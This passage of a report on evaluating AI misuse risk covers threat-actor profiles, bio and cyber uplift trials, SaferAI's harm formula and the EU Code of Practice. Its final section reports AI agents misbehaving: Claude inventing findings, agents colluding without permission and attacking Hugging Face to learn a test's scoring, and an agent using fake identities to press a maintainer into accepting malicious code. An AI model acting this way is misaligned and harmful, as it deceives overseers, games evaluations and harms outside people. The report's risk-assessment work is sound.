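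An actor profile gives a reason for choosing one number over the other. A gang looking for flaws in its own copy of a hospital's software can fail a hundred times without anyone noticing, so its computing budget sets the limit. Once the gang is inside the hospital's network, any failed attempt could set off an alarm, so even five attempts might be too many. In a laboratory, one failure can waste weeks of work and materials that are hard to replace. One actor can therefore need different limits for different tasks in the same attack.

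Two of Zhang's example profiles show how the choice of threat actor shapes the other settings of an evaluation. One is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone in a shared university laboratory. The other is a group of five criminals with moderate funds and little knowledge of their target. For the researcher, Zhang suggests recruiting participants with doctoral training and testing whether the model helps them plan. For the criminals, the test should measure whether the model speeds up research on a target and makes particular attacks possible with less expertise. Labelling both "moderately capable" would hide these differences.

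### What to compare the model with

The result also depends on what participants without the model use instead. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task with ordinary web search, 25% with last year's free chatbot and 30% with the new model. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over web search but only five over the chatbot. The larger figure measures how much AI in general has changed what novices can do, and the smaller one measures what this release adds.

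A developer that compares each new model only with the previous one can miss a gradual rise. If each release adds five points and the threshold for concern is ten, four releases can take novices from 10% to 30% without any one release crossing it. Evaluators should therefore report both comparisons.

Web search without AI is also becoming an artificial baseline, because search engines now show AI summaries by default and real attackers have no reason to avoid them. In recent trials, researchers had to block these summaries or tell participants not to use them.

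Comparisons with experts need similar care. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological tasks that require software tools, the evaluators recruited biologists with doctorates or equivalent industry experience. The biologists got $200 for each task they finished, had at most five hours per task and could not use AI. A model that beats them has done better than an expert can in those few hours, but a state programme could give the same expert a year and a team.

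### Trials of written and computer work

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks*, a team from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave novices eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants came from fields such as philosophy and political science, and alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long computing task each, either with the models or without them.

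The team reports that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with the models. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times, so the reported figure better fits the increase in their odds of a correct answer. On SecureBio's virology questions, novices scored 5.1% without the models and 27.7% with them. Experts scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had ample time.

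Participants showed no uplift on one set of tasks, a long virology exercise, scoring 58% without the models and 53% with them. The team had given everybody the key scientific paper, and suspects this removed the need for help finding it. If so, the models help on such tasks partly by locating the right source, and an actor who already has it would gain less.

The models also often did better alone than the novices who used them. The novices' results may therefore understate what an attacker could do by learning to trust the model more.

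The UK's AISI tested whether non-experts could write a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. According to CSIS, those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of succeeding as those with only the internet. The increase in percentage points depends on the control group's success rate. For example, a 10% success rate without the model would rise to about 34% with it, and a 50% rate would rise to about 82%. CSIS stresses that participants wrote protocols and did not carry them out.

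Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, ran a much larger trial at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. They asked 527 non-experts to write attack plans for fictional scenarios, some using an unnamed, then-unreleased model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones were written using the model.

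The researchers defined the actor by a minimum and a maximum level of education. In three of the four fields, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a relevant degree. The scenarios added a life story, a motive and a budget, which was $75,000 for a nuclear smuggler and $7,500 for the lone attackers in the other three fields.

One group wrote plans with the model from the start. Another wrote plans without it and revised them with its help on a second day. A control group worked for one day without it. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant, be at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. Only the improvement in the radiological field met all three criteria. Amazon then added safeguards in that area, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when the researchers repeated the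 test.

No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day could have come from four more hours of work. But the rule that both kinds of plan must improve could understate the model's effect. A model that greatly helped people start from nothing, but didn't help them revise, would not count as giving material uplift. Gupta and colleagues found that the two effects went in opposite directions in at least one field.

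### A trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical work. Earlier laboratory trials had at most ten participants, while this one had 153. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

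The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions beyond safety training and a description of each goal. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used the models.

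Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The easiest core task was growing cells, which 69% completed with the models and 55% without. Those with the models succeeded about six days sooner. The group with the models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

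Too few people finished for the trial to show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

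In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results came out. Hong and colleagues report predictions for the core tasks of 12% without the models and 27% with them. Developers often rely on similar experts to judge what a benchmark score means for real attackers, so an error of this size is a reason to test such judgements where possible.

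The five successes without a model show that the baseline for novices was above zero. But this doesn't mean that one undergraduate in 15 could make a virus at home, because the participants didn't have to find materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous process.

### Why writing and laboratory work can give different results

Participants in the laboratory trial and the trial by Scale AI and its partners used models from the same generation, so newer models don't explain why the trials differed. These included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which had already outscored nearly all the experts on SecureBio's virology questions.

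One likely explanation is that the written tests supplied the questions, whereas novices in the laboratory had to notice that something was wrong, work out what to ask and judge the answer. In one task, novices had to choose genetic material, and the models often recommended the wrong items. Participants with access to the models submitted their first orders sooner, but their orders were correct about as often as other participants' orders.

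Some skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. By the end of the trial, participants with access to the models thought less of them, while participants without access had become more convinced that the models would have helped.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, since the laboratory trial could have missed a real gain. Written trials are still useful for judging whether a model helps with planning. But a developer who wants to claim that novices can or can't make something needs evidence from people who tried to make it or a safe substitute.

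### Experts and newer models

Most of these trials leave out experts, for which Gupta and colleagues give two reasons. The stronger is that most developers ask in their policies whether a model enables people who were not a threat before. The other is that experts can already plan attacks, so including them would inflate the measured uplift. But their existing ability cancels out if the control group contains equally skilled experts.

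Testing novices still leaves a gap in the evidence about people with more training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Zhang's radicalised researcher would be too educated to take part in Amazon's trial. OpenAI included 50 experts and 50 students in an early trial with GPT-4 in 2024, and Gupta and colleagues summarise the result as mild uplift at most.

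RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* tested 157 people with several levels of computer security skill between September 2025 and January 2026. They attempted challenges such as finding and exploiting software flaws, half of them with AI tools. RAND reports limited evidence of uplift, but the models it names, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are much weaker than current models. For example, OpenAI's Astra can break into a current browser largely by itself.

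With a model like that, the attacker's skill matters less. If the model can carry out the whole task, a novice's uplift is close to the model's success rate, and a capability test may measure it faster than a trial with people. Trials are still necessary where somebody has to do physical work, but as of October 2026, no published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with a model released that year.

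A trial can also measure how well safeguards work if one group gets the model with its protections and another gets it without them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a comment on NIST's draft, recommends adding groups with different levels of protection. The trials by Hong et al. and Gupta et al. don't make that comparison, so they can't show how much of the uplift a safeguard would remove.

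### Actors that nobody described

An evaluator can measure uplift only for the actors on the list. A hospital technician with a grudge might have little money, no accomplices and no skill with AI, and so look harmless in most of Zhang's rows, but the technician's password removes the hardest part of the attack. Although Zhang's infrastructure tiers allow for insiders and RAND puts them on the same level as crime syndicates, the evaluator still has to remember to include one.

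People can also work together on an attack. A biology student may be unable to run advanced software, and a programmer may know no biology. If the evaluator tests these two profiles separately, the model might not help either person enough to cause concern. A simple precaution is to add a profile that combines the student's knowledge and laboratory access with the programmer's skill.

Well-meaning users don't fit the scheme, because they have no harmful aim to describe. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security expects accidents to make up a significant share of cases, since most people use models for good purposes. Its comment gives the example of a model whose instructions for making a supposedly harmless substance produce a toxic one. The center has no count of such cases, so the size of the share is a guess. It also notes that NIST's draft deals with unintentional harm in one sentence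 of its appendix on chemistry and biology.

A misuse evaluation could easily miss such accidents. A red team that asks for dangerous substances won't discover that the model gives an unsafe answer to a student who wants a safe one. An evaluator can test for this by giving ordinary users harmless goals and checking whether the model's advice involves hazards it didn't mention.

Uplift has no clear meaning for an AI agent that attacks on its own, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, because there is no person whose results could serve as the baseline.

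### How exact a profile should be

Zhang's tiers allow 12,500 profiles, and no evaluator can test more than a handful. An exact profile can also suggest more knowledge about attackers than anyone has. Magic's figure of $1 million is easy to test against, but that doesn't make an attacker with $1 million more likely than one with $200,000.

Zhang's own examples don't fit the tiers neatly. Zhang puts the radicalised researcher in the tier for people who run their own models, though the researcher has little experience with AI beyond ordinary consumer products. The criminal group rents its infrastructure, but Zhang puts it in the tier for people who own and control theirs. If Zhang, who wrote the definitions, places actors a tier too high, other evaluators will probably disagree about borderline cases.

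Zhang allows ranges, such as "up to one month", which are often more honest than a single tier. The evaluator can then test both ends of the range. If the model gives little help to a gang with either one week or one month, the exact figure doesn't matter. If the results differ, the evaluator should report that, because the decision depends on an assumption about the gang's patience.

Zhang's attributes leave out intent, although it can change the tasks. A ransomware gang that attacks a hospital wants the hospital to pay, and may try to avoid deaths that would bring a larger police response. Someone who wants patients to die would choose different systems to attack and might not care about getting caught. A motive is worth recording when it changes the target, the method or the risks the attacker will accept.

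A full life story is harder to justify. Amazon's participants received about a page on their attacker's past and path to extremism, but they were volunteers playing a role. The researchers used the same kind of attacker in three of the four fields and did not vary the story within a field, so we can't tell from their results whether the story affected the plans.

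## Combining the schemes: from threat profiles to a risk estimate

However exact an attacker's profile is, an evaluator can't tell from it how many such attackers there are or how much damage each would do. Estimating the risk of a release takes all four schemes, each for a different job:

1. Use harm to decide what matters, with one threshold for a single incident and another for a year's total.
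2. Use hazards and capabilities to find routes to those harms.
3. Use actors to set baselines, by asking who might take each route and how far they would get without the model.
4. Write a threat profile for every route that still looks serious.
5. Mark the bottleneck in each profile, and test first the bottlenecks that several profiles share.
6. Combine the test results with the baselines to estimate the harm.

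The profile should include the steps that a model can't help with. NIST points out that existing protections, such as controls on physical materials, may affect the real risk much more than the model does. If an evaluator leaves those steps out, every route looks easier than it is.

Shared bottlenecks set the order of testing. Suppose getting into a protected network is the hardest step in nine profiles and writing a convincing email is the hardest in two. The network test should come first unless the two email profiles could lead to much worse harm. If the model gives no help with entry, the evaluator can lower the risk estimate for all nine, provided the attackers can't buy access to the network.

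In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) suggest investigating a single malicious use in three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. The evaluator first asks whether the system can do the harmful task even once, then how well it does the task compared with other methods, and finally whether people use it that way in practice. If the system falls slightly short at the first stage, the evaluator should still treat the use as plausible, since further training or better tools might enable it to do the task.

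The stages supply different parts of a risk estimate. Red-teaming can show that an attack could succeed, and experiments can show roughly how likely it is to succeed. Only observed use gives direct evidence of how many people try, and most of that evidence arrives after release. It comes from developers' monitoring, investigations by journalists and researchers, and incident databases, all of which miss attackers who hide well.

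### How to cut 300 combinations

Suppose an evaluator lists 6 hazards, 10 capabilities and 5 tiers of actor. They form 6 × 10 × 5 = 300 combinations, and at one week each, a team would need almost six years to study them all. Three cuts could reduce the list to 24:

| Cut | Combinations left | What the evaluator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the four capabilities that each hazard seems to need most | 120 | routes that use a skill in an unexpected way |
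| Drop the two actor tiers least likely to attempt such attacks | 72 | people who would attempt one only with the model's help |
| Merge combinations that look alike, three at a time | 24 | differences between targets, such as a small clinic and a large hospital |

The evaluator can reduce the number of tests further. How well a model finds software flaws by itself doesn't depend on who is using it, so one capability test can serve all five tiers. The evaluator still has to measure or estimate baselines separately for each tier, because they vary with the actor.

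Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, their lists of attackers, targets and types of attack produced 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone. In a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) settled on nine scenarios. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, removed unrealistic and duplicate ones, and kept only those in which they expected AI to help noticeably.

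Each of these rules could exclude important scenarios. Past attacks are a poor guide to what a new capability makes possible. The team removed amateurs who attack critical infrastructure because amateurs generally can't do this, but a strong enough model might enable them to. Keeping only scenarios where AI is expected to help also makes the choice of what to study depend on a guess about the answer. Murray and colleagues partly allowed for this by pairing some scenarios. For instance, they modelled ransomware attacks on both small and large companies to see whether AI would let the same gangs attack better-defended targets.

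An evaluator should record the reason for every cut. If the reason was "amateurs can't do this", someone can recheck it when the next model is released.

### The formula

SaferAI's models all use the same basic formula:

**Expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success**

"Expected" means the average over many imagined years, not a prediction for any single year. The number of actors and attempts reflects how many attacks there are, and the chance of success reflects how good they are. A model can increase the number of attacks, their chance of success, or the damage from each success.

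The chance of success is itself a product. If an attack has three necessary steps, the evaluator multiplies the chance of completing the first, the chance of completing the second given the first, and the chance of completing the third given the first two.

The conditions matter because success at one step is often a sign that the next will be easy. Suppose half of all hospitals have weak security, and an attacker has an 80% chance of completing each of three steps at those hospitals and a 20% chance at the others. Averaged over all hospitals, the chance for each step is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. But the true chance of completing all three steps is about 26%, because an attacker who completes the first is probably at a hospital with weak security, where the later steps are easier too.

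Some steps can be done in more than one way. A gang might be able to try both a stolen password and a software flaw to get in, with a 30% chance of success each way. If the two are independent, its chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. A safeguard that completely blocks help with one would still leave a 30% chance of getting in by the other.

The evaluator must also decide how finely to divide an attack. Murray and colleagues explain that smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test. But a detailed chain of steps leaves out routes that experts would have allowed for if asked about the attack as a whole. Experts may also picture different methods for the same small step, so their combined estimates might not describe any real attack. The team therefore leaves out steps that an attacker could skip and tries not to count the same obstacle twice.

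The formula offers a simple way to find a bottleneck. If a model made a step certain to succeed, it would multiply the total harm by one divided by the step's current chance of success. Doing this for a step with a 20% chance could raise the harm fivefold, while doing it for a step with an 85% chance could add only about 18%. To save effort, Murray and colleagues did not ask experts about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

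### Ransomware against hospitals, with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose 200 criminal groups attack hospitals, each making two attempts a year. A new model doubles their chance of locking enough records to stop the hospital from working normally, but it doesn't help them get into a network or reach the important systems. It also attracts 100 new groups, which do as well as the old ones.

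| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 300 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of getting in | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of then reaching the important systems | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance of then locking the records | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Successes per year | 12 | 36 |
| Harm per success | $10 million | $10 million |
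| **Expected yearly harm** | **$120 million** | **$360 million** |

The model triples the expected harm, adding $240 million a year. The better last step alone would raise the number of successes from 12 to 24, and the new groups alone would raise it to 18. Together they raise it to 36, which is more than the sum of their separate effects, because the new groups also benefit from the better last step.

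None of the four schemes would have produced this result alone. An evaluator who tested only for severe single incidents would find that each $10 million attack is a hundredth of the $1 billion threshold in California's law. Even the whole year's harm is well below $1 billion. A yearly threshold of, say, $200 million would catch the increase because the total rises past it.

A hazard list would have produced a refusal rate, perhaps 98% for requests that mention ransomware, but not the number of groups that get help anyway. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can fully use a model, because determined people can still bypass safeguards, but they suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. If safeguards kept half the old groups and half the new ones from getting any help, and the blocked newcomers gave up, there would be 24 successes instead of 36, and the model would add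 $120 million instead of $240 million.

A capability test of the last step would correctly show the success rate doubling from 20% to 40%, but an estimate of harm based on that result would be $240 million and would miss the other $120 million from the new groups. A test of only how well the model gets into networks would have shown no change.

An uplift trial of complete attacks would have to detect a rise in the success rate from 3% to 6%. By a standard calculation, the trial would need about 750 attempts with the model and 750 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. A trial of the last step alone would need only about 80 of each, which is another reason to test bottlenecks first. Neither trial could show that 100 new groups would join. For that, the evaluator needs evidence about criminals' choices, such as how quickly they took up earlier tools.

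The result is less certain than the table makes it look. If the chance of completing the last step with the model is between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 20 and 200 groups might join, the expected harm could be anywhere from $198 million to $600 million. The whole range is above $120 million, so we can still conclude that the model adds harm, but not that it triples it.

The average harm per success doesn't show how likely a very large loss is. An average of $10 million could mean that every successful attack costs about that much and no incident comes near $1 billion. It could also mean that one success in 100 costs $1 billion, perhaps because it stops a supplier that many hospitals share, while the others cost almost nothing. In that case, the chance of at least one $1 billion incident in a year would rise from about 11% with 12 successes to 30% with 36. The evaluator should therefore report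 the chance of exceeding each threshold as well as the average.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

There are few published models of this kind. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop, says that only a few publications form the methodological basis for modelling AI-enabled risks. It outlines two approaches, SaferAI's and one that uses a network of linked probabilities to set risk thresholds.

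SaferAI's nine scenarios range from amateurs redirecting companies' invoices to spies stealing weapons designs. Murray and colleagues estimated all harm in dollars without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a future AI that could complete every task on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Because cyber scores rose so quickly in 2026, the estimates for the future AI may now be more relevant than those for the AI of October 2025.

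The team drew its baselines from incident reports, police and government data, and security companies' statistics, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. Good figures were rare, because victims often don't report attacks and attackers don't publish their failures. For ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, the team started with a rough estimate of 700 criminal partners of ransomware services. It assumed that about 200 of these were groups of around ten people, that 40% of those groups attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of the groups still counted both stole and locked data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw. This left about ten groups.

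The number of attempts was no easier to find. An estimate based on the groups' working time gave 150 a year, one based on past successes gave 350, and one based on how often a gang needs to get paid gave about 400. The team chose 200 as the most likely value. Some of its baseline ranges for this scenario were very wide:

| Input | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
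| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of running malicious software | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 50% | 65% | 80% |

The most likely values for the first two rows imply 2,000 attempts a year. The number would be 75 if both values were at the bottom of their ranges and 20,000 if both were at the top. Both are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the number of attempts is this uncertain before anybody has estimated what AI adds.

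The team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate AI's effect, and nine agreed. Each expert saw benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated, for example, a gang's chance of getting into a network with an AI that could do a given task and all the easier ones. They gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. After discussing their reasons in a workshop, they estimated again. The ransomware model alone had ten inputs and five levels of difficulty, so it could require 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

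That was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and multiplied them to get a distribution of yearly harm.

Seven of the nine scenarios showed more harm with the AI of October 2025 than without AI, and amateur phishing had the largest relative increase. No single input explained the increases across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important one. Harm was even higher with AI that could complete both benchmarks.

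In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, estimated harm fell with the 2025 models. The simulated experts expected unreliable AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off some high values and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues think both effects contributed, so the results are only weak evidence that AI would make these attackers less dangerous.

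In the ransomware scenario, which both humans and the AI model estimated, the result depended on who made the estimates. For the chances of completing steps, the AI model's answers were within 6% of the humans' on average, but for quantities such as the number of groups, they were up to 70% lower. Multiplying three quantities that were each 70% too low would give a product about 37 times too small. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as the AI model's, so the eight scenarios that rely on simulated experts may understate the risk. The humans also made mistakes. One put an input at a third of its baseline value, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

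The models also leave out most of what defenders might do in response. If hospitals use AI to find and fix flaws before criminals do, the harm could be lower than estimated. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact figures for now and consider them more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities.

### Ranges instead of exact figures

When the inputs are this uncertain, an evaluator can use broad bands. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, takes this approach. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear plants and spacecraft, tracing the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimating how likely and how severe each one is.

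Engineers can calculate a power grid's failure rate by combining the known failure rates of its parts. An AI model has no such parts, and its behaviour can change when somebody retrains it or gives it new tools. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in bands that can each span a factor of ten. They also ask assessors to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice, so that others can see which conclusions fail if an assumption is wrong.

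Their search for dangers starts from the system's capabilities, knowledge of particular fields, tools and access. Assessors then trace paths from these features to possible harms, and also work backwards from harms. This is close to the combined procedure above, and it may help them find dangers that aren't on a standard list. However, it takes a lot of work, and Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming.

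They estimate likelihood by multiplying three chances: that the capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. Using broad bands for each chance avoids false precision, but multiplying them widens the range of the result. Suppose the chance that the capability exists is between 10% and 100%, and the other two are each between 1% and 10%. The chance of harm is then between 0.001% and 1%. That thousandfold range might be enough to rank the risk against one that is clearly much larger, but it is too wide to show whether a safeguard has halved the risk.

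### Whether guesses deserve a dollar figure

Critics can object that such models make guesswork look like measurement. A board that sees "$360 million a year" may treat it like a figure from the accounts, even if it came from nine volunteers who disagreed with one another. Repeating the calculation thousands of times doesn't correct a mistaken belief that the experts share. Risk figures in aviation can have a much firmer basis. According to Murray and colleagues, American rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Manufacturers can test parts and study decades of flights, whereas data on harm clearly caused by AI misuse are scarce.

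SaferAI's main reply is that numbers make mistakes easier to find. Two experts might both agree to "a significant increase" even if one expects 20 new gangs and the other expects 200, and giving numbers shows them where they disagree. Numbers can also be checked against later data. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures don't change, the difference needs to be explained.

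The second point works better for large predicted increases than for small ones. In the invented hospital example, if the attacks were independent, the number of successes in a year would usually fall between about 6 and 19 without the model, and between about 25 and 48 with it. A year of good records could therefore confirm that successful attacks had tripled, though not that AI was the cause. A 20% rise would be too small to distinguish from chance variation. The records would also have to be much better than the ones SaferAI found, and they would come too late for the release decision.

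Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would accept whatever numbers he was given. They secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was to review, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was one reviewer in one field, and deliberately false numbers and reasons may be easier to spot than honest mistakes.

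The objection is a good reason not to compare a single figure with a legal threshold, but a weaker reason to avoid estimates altogether, because capability thresholds also depend on estimates. The evaluator should publish the range next to the average, say which inputs came from data and which from opinion, and check whether the decision would change anywhere within the range. If it would, the next test should reduce the uncertainty in the input responsible.

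### Open and specified risks in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, also combines several schemes. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from these models.

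Signatories begin with an open search for risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, taking into account past incidents and what they know about similar models. Whatever they find, they must also assess four specified risks, which Murray and colleagues list as CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They then write scenarios for every risk from both steps.

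The open search starts from harm, while the four specified risks are a mix of different kinds, like those in SB 53. Specifying the four risks stops a developer from leaving out a well-known danger because it is inconvenient, and the open search allows for dangers that nobody had in mind in 2025. The scenarios then have to connect these broad headings to particular ways harm could happen.

This structure could cover the hospital attacks even though no single one is a catastrophe. Under the AI Act, systemic risk depends on whether the effects are significant and can spread widely, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. A developer could therefore assess 36 separate attacks together. California's threshold doesn't encourage this because it applies to a single incident.

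The Code largely lets developers decide how much work to do, so two of them could follow it and produce results that nobody can compare. It calls for an appropriate number of scenarios in appropriate detail, so one company might write three for cyber offence and another thirty. It also requires estimates of probability and severity but accepts them in words, such as "unlikely" and "high".

SaferAI designed its method for all four specified risks but has tested it mainly on cyberattacks. The formula is harder to apply to the other three. Loss of control, for example, has no AI-free baseline to compare against, and for harmful manipulation, a developer would first have to decide what counts as one attempt and as a success.

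## Checking what the structure misses: novel and combined threats

An open search for risks, like the one in the EU's code, finds only the risks the searchers think of. To find gaps, they can check whether their own tests would have caught threats that surprised other people.

### A coverage check

The check needs two teams, only one of which knows the cases:

1. The informed team picks a real case and a cut-off date shortly before the case became public.
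2. It gives the other team the scheme's categories as they stood on that date, with a summary of what models could do at the time.
3. The uninformed team writes the tests that the scheme calls for, within a fixed budget.
4. The informed team compares those tests with the case. A test catches the case if its result would have given somebody a good reason to act.
5. For every miss, the teams record the reason. Perhaps no category covered the case, or a category covered it but the test measured something else, or several tests each covered a part.

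With an unlimited budget, a scheme with thousands of entries would catch almost any threat. Evaluations miss threats for different reasons, which call for different fixes. For example, if "hacking" is already on the list but its test is too easy to pass, adding another category won't help.

Specialists usually know the famous cases already, so evaluators can use lesser-known incidents, or have a language model write the tests if its training data ended before the cut-off date. They should also include cases where AI turned out to add nothing, to check that the scheme doesn't always raise the alarm.

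A few cases can expose a weakness but can't show that coverage is good. If a scheme catches 4 out of 4 randomly chosen cases, it could still be missing up to 53% of all such cases, at 95% confidence. If it catches 20 out of 20, it could be missing up to 14%. Publicly known cases are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Four cases that surprised people

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a spying operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002, which used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, and succeeded in a handful of intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the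 tactical work. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face during a capability test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes dangerous actions "that no human directed". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

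Later that month, an agent in a British government test tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models, which had some safety filters switched off and access to the internet. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, the agent created fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

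Mirror life, which doesn't exist yet, would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Scientists had discussed the idea for decades. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. Creating mirror life had been a long-term goal for some of them. The group thought it was probably at least a decade away.

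The table applies the check to these cases, using the kinds of categories and tests that were common just before each became known.

| Case | Starting from harm | Hazard list | Capability list | Threat actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage | Partly: only if stolen secrets count as a harm | No: "hacking" was an entry, but the usual tests were single requests | Partly: tests showed the skills but not their use on 30 targets | Partly: state groups were on some lists, but trials mostly tested novices |
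| Hugging Face incident | Partly: a search could include attacks without an attacker, but the known damage was far below legal thresholds | No: nobody made a prohibited request | Partly: tests covered the skills but not cooperation between separate agents | No: there was no malicious user |
| AISI's July 2026 runs | Partly: tampered software is a well-known cause of widespread damage | No: nobody asked for deception | Partly: tests scored breaking into systems, not pressure on people | No: there was no malicious user |
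| Mirror life | Partly: only if somebody looked for organisms that nobody had made | No: ordinary lists named existing organisms | Partly: tests of biological design covered some of the skills | No: well-meaning scientists on a ten-year project fit no attacker's profile |

Another evaluator could reasonably disagree with several of these verdicts. The selection is also unfair to hazard lists, because all four cases are surprises and a list is designed for known dangers that people ask about openly. A fair comparison would include some ordinary crimes that a list might catch and a capability test might miss.

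Even so, "partly" in the capability column means that a test can seem to cover a threat but miss part of it. Anthropic had measured cyber capabilities doubling in six months and expected them to keep growing, but it was still struck by how quickly they did so at scale. Its tests correctly showed capabilities increasing, but a score for one attack doesn't show what happens when a group runs many at once.

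A combined scheme might have caught AISI's case. An evaluator who starts from the harm of tampered software has to list the steps that lead to it, including getting past the person who reviews the code. That step would have been a reason to test deception, with staff playing the maintainers. AISI's exercise measured only whether the agent could solve a technical challenge, and the institute writes that the behaviour reached an extent and severity "we did not anticipate".

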